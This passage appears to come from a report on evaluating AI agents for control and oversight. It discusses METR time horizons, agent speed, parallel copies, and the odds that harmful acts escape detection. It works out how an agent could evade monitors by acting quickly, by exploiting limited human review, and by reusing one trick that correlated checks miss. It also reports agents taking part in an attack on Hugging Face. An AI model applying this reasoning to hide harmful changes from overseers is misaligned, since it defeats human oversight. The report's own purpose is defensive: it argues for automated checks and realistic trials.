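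METR's scale is now too short for the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Extending the scale means finding tasks that take skilled people days or weeks and paying people to do them. Values below 16 hours are also somewhat uncertain. When METR corrected an assumption in its curve fitting in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A developer could use the horizon to follow progress, but couldn't currently test whether a model had reached a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

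### Speed and copies

Time horizons measure how long people take to do a task, and a model may finish the same task in a few minutes. Users can also run many copies of the model at once. METR's August 2026 report on an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part.

Suppose overseers have an independent 1% chance of noticing each harmful act. An agent that performs n such acts goes entirely unnoticed with probability 0.99^n.

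| Harmful acts | Chance that all go unnoticed | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 990 |

With a thousand acts, the agent is almost certain to set off an alarm, even though about 990 of the acts get past the overseers. A plan that depends on nobody suspecting anything until the end will therefore almost certainly fail. The agent would have to cut the chance of detection to about 1 in 1,400 per act to have even a 50% chance of hiding all thousand. But if each act does irreversible damage, the alarm may come too late to help much.

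An agent that is only as good as a human engineer at concealing harmful changes can still make far more of them before anyone responds, because it works faster. If each change has a 1% chance of being detected, there is an even chance of detection by the 69th change. An engineer who makes two a week would reach that point after about eight months, and an agent that makes a thousand an hour would reach it in about four minutes. If the overseers need an hour to respond to the first alarm, the engineer will probably do nothing more in that time, but the agent will make another thousand changes. A human baseline for concealment would not capture this difference, so the developer also needs to limit how much an agent can do before someone responds.

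The calculation assumes that overseers check every act equally well, but human reviewers can't do that as the number of acts grows. Suppose they have time to examine only 20 changes a day, chosen at random, and spot the harm in one of every twenty harmful changes they examine. If an agent makes 100 changes in a day, all of them harmful, each has a 1% chance of detection, and the chance that all go unnoticed is 36%, much as before. If the agent makes 1,000 such changes, the reviewers still examine only 20, so the chance remains 36%. The extra 900 changes add to the damage without making discovery more likely. Making more harmful changes raises an agent's risk of being caught only if the number of checks grows too, which is a good reason to use automated checks even if each one is less likely than a person to spot harm.

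Copies of one model aren't independent either. They will often use the same trick, and an automated check that misses it once will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, the checks catch either every use of a trick or none, and the 1% is the share of tricks they catch. An agent that used one trick a thousand times would then have a 99% chance of never being caught, instead of the 0.004% chance it would have if each use were caught independently. A trial in which each attempt used a different trick would give the same 1% in both cases.

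Using one trick everywhere is risky because overseers who find one example know what to search for and may find all the others. Copies that divide up the work also have to communicate, which can leave records. But more participants don't always mean earlier discovery, as the ACFE figures for groups of fraudsters show.

The combined approach already requires a trial at the volume of work the system will produce. The developer should also run as many copies as it expects to deploy, let them communicate if they will be able to in deployment, and record how much they did between the first alarm and when someone stopped them.
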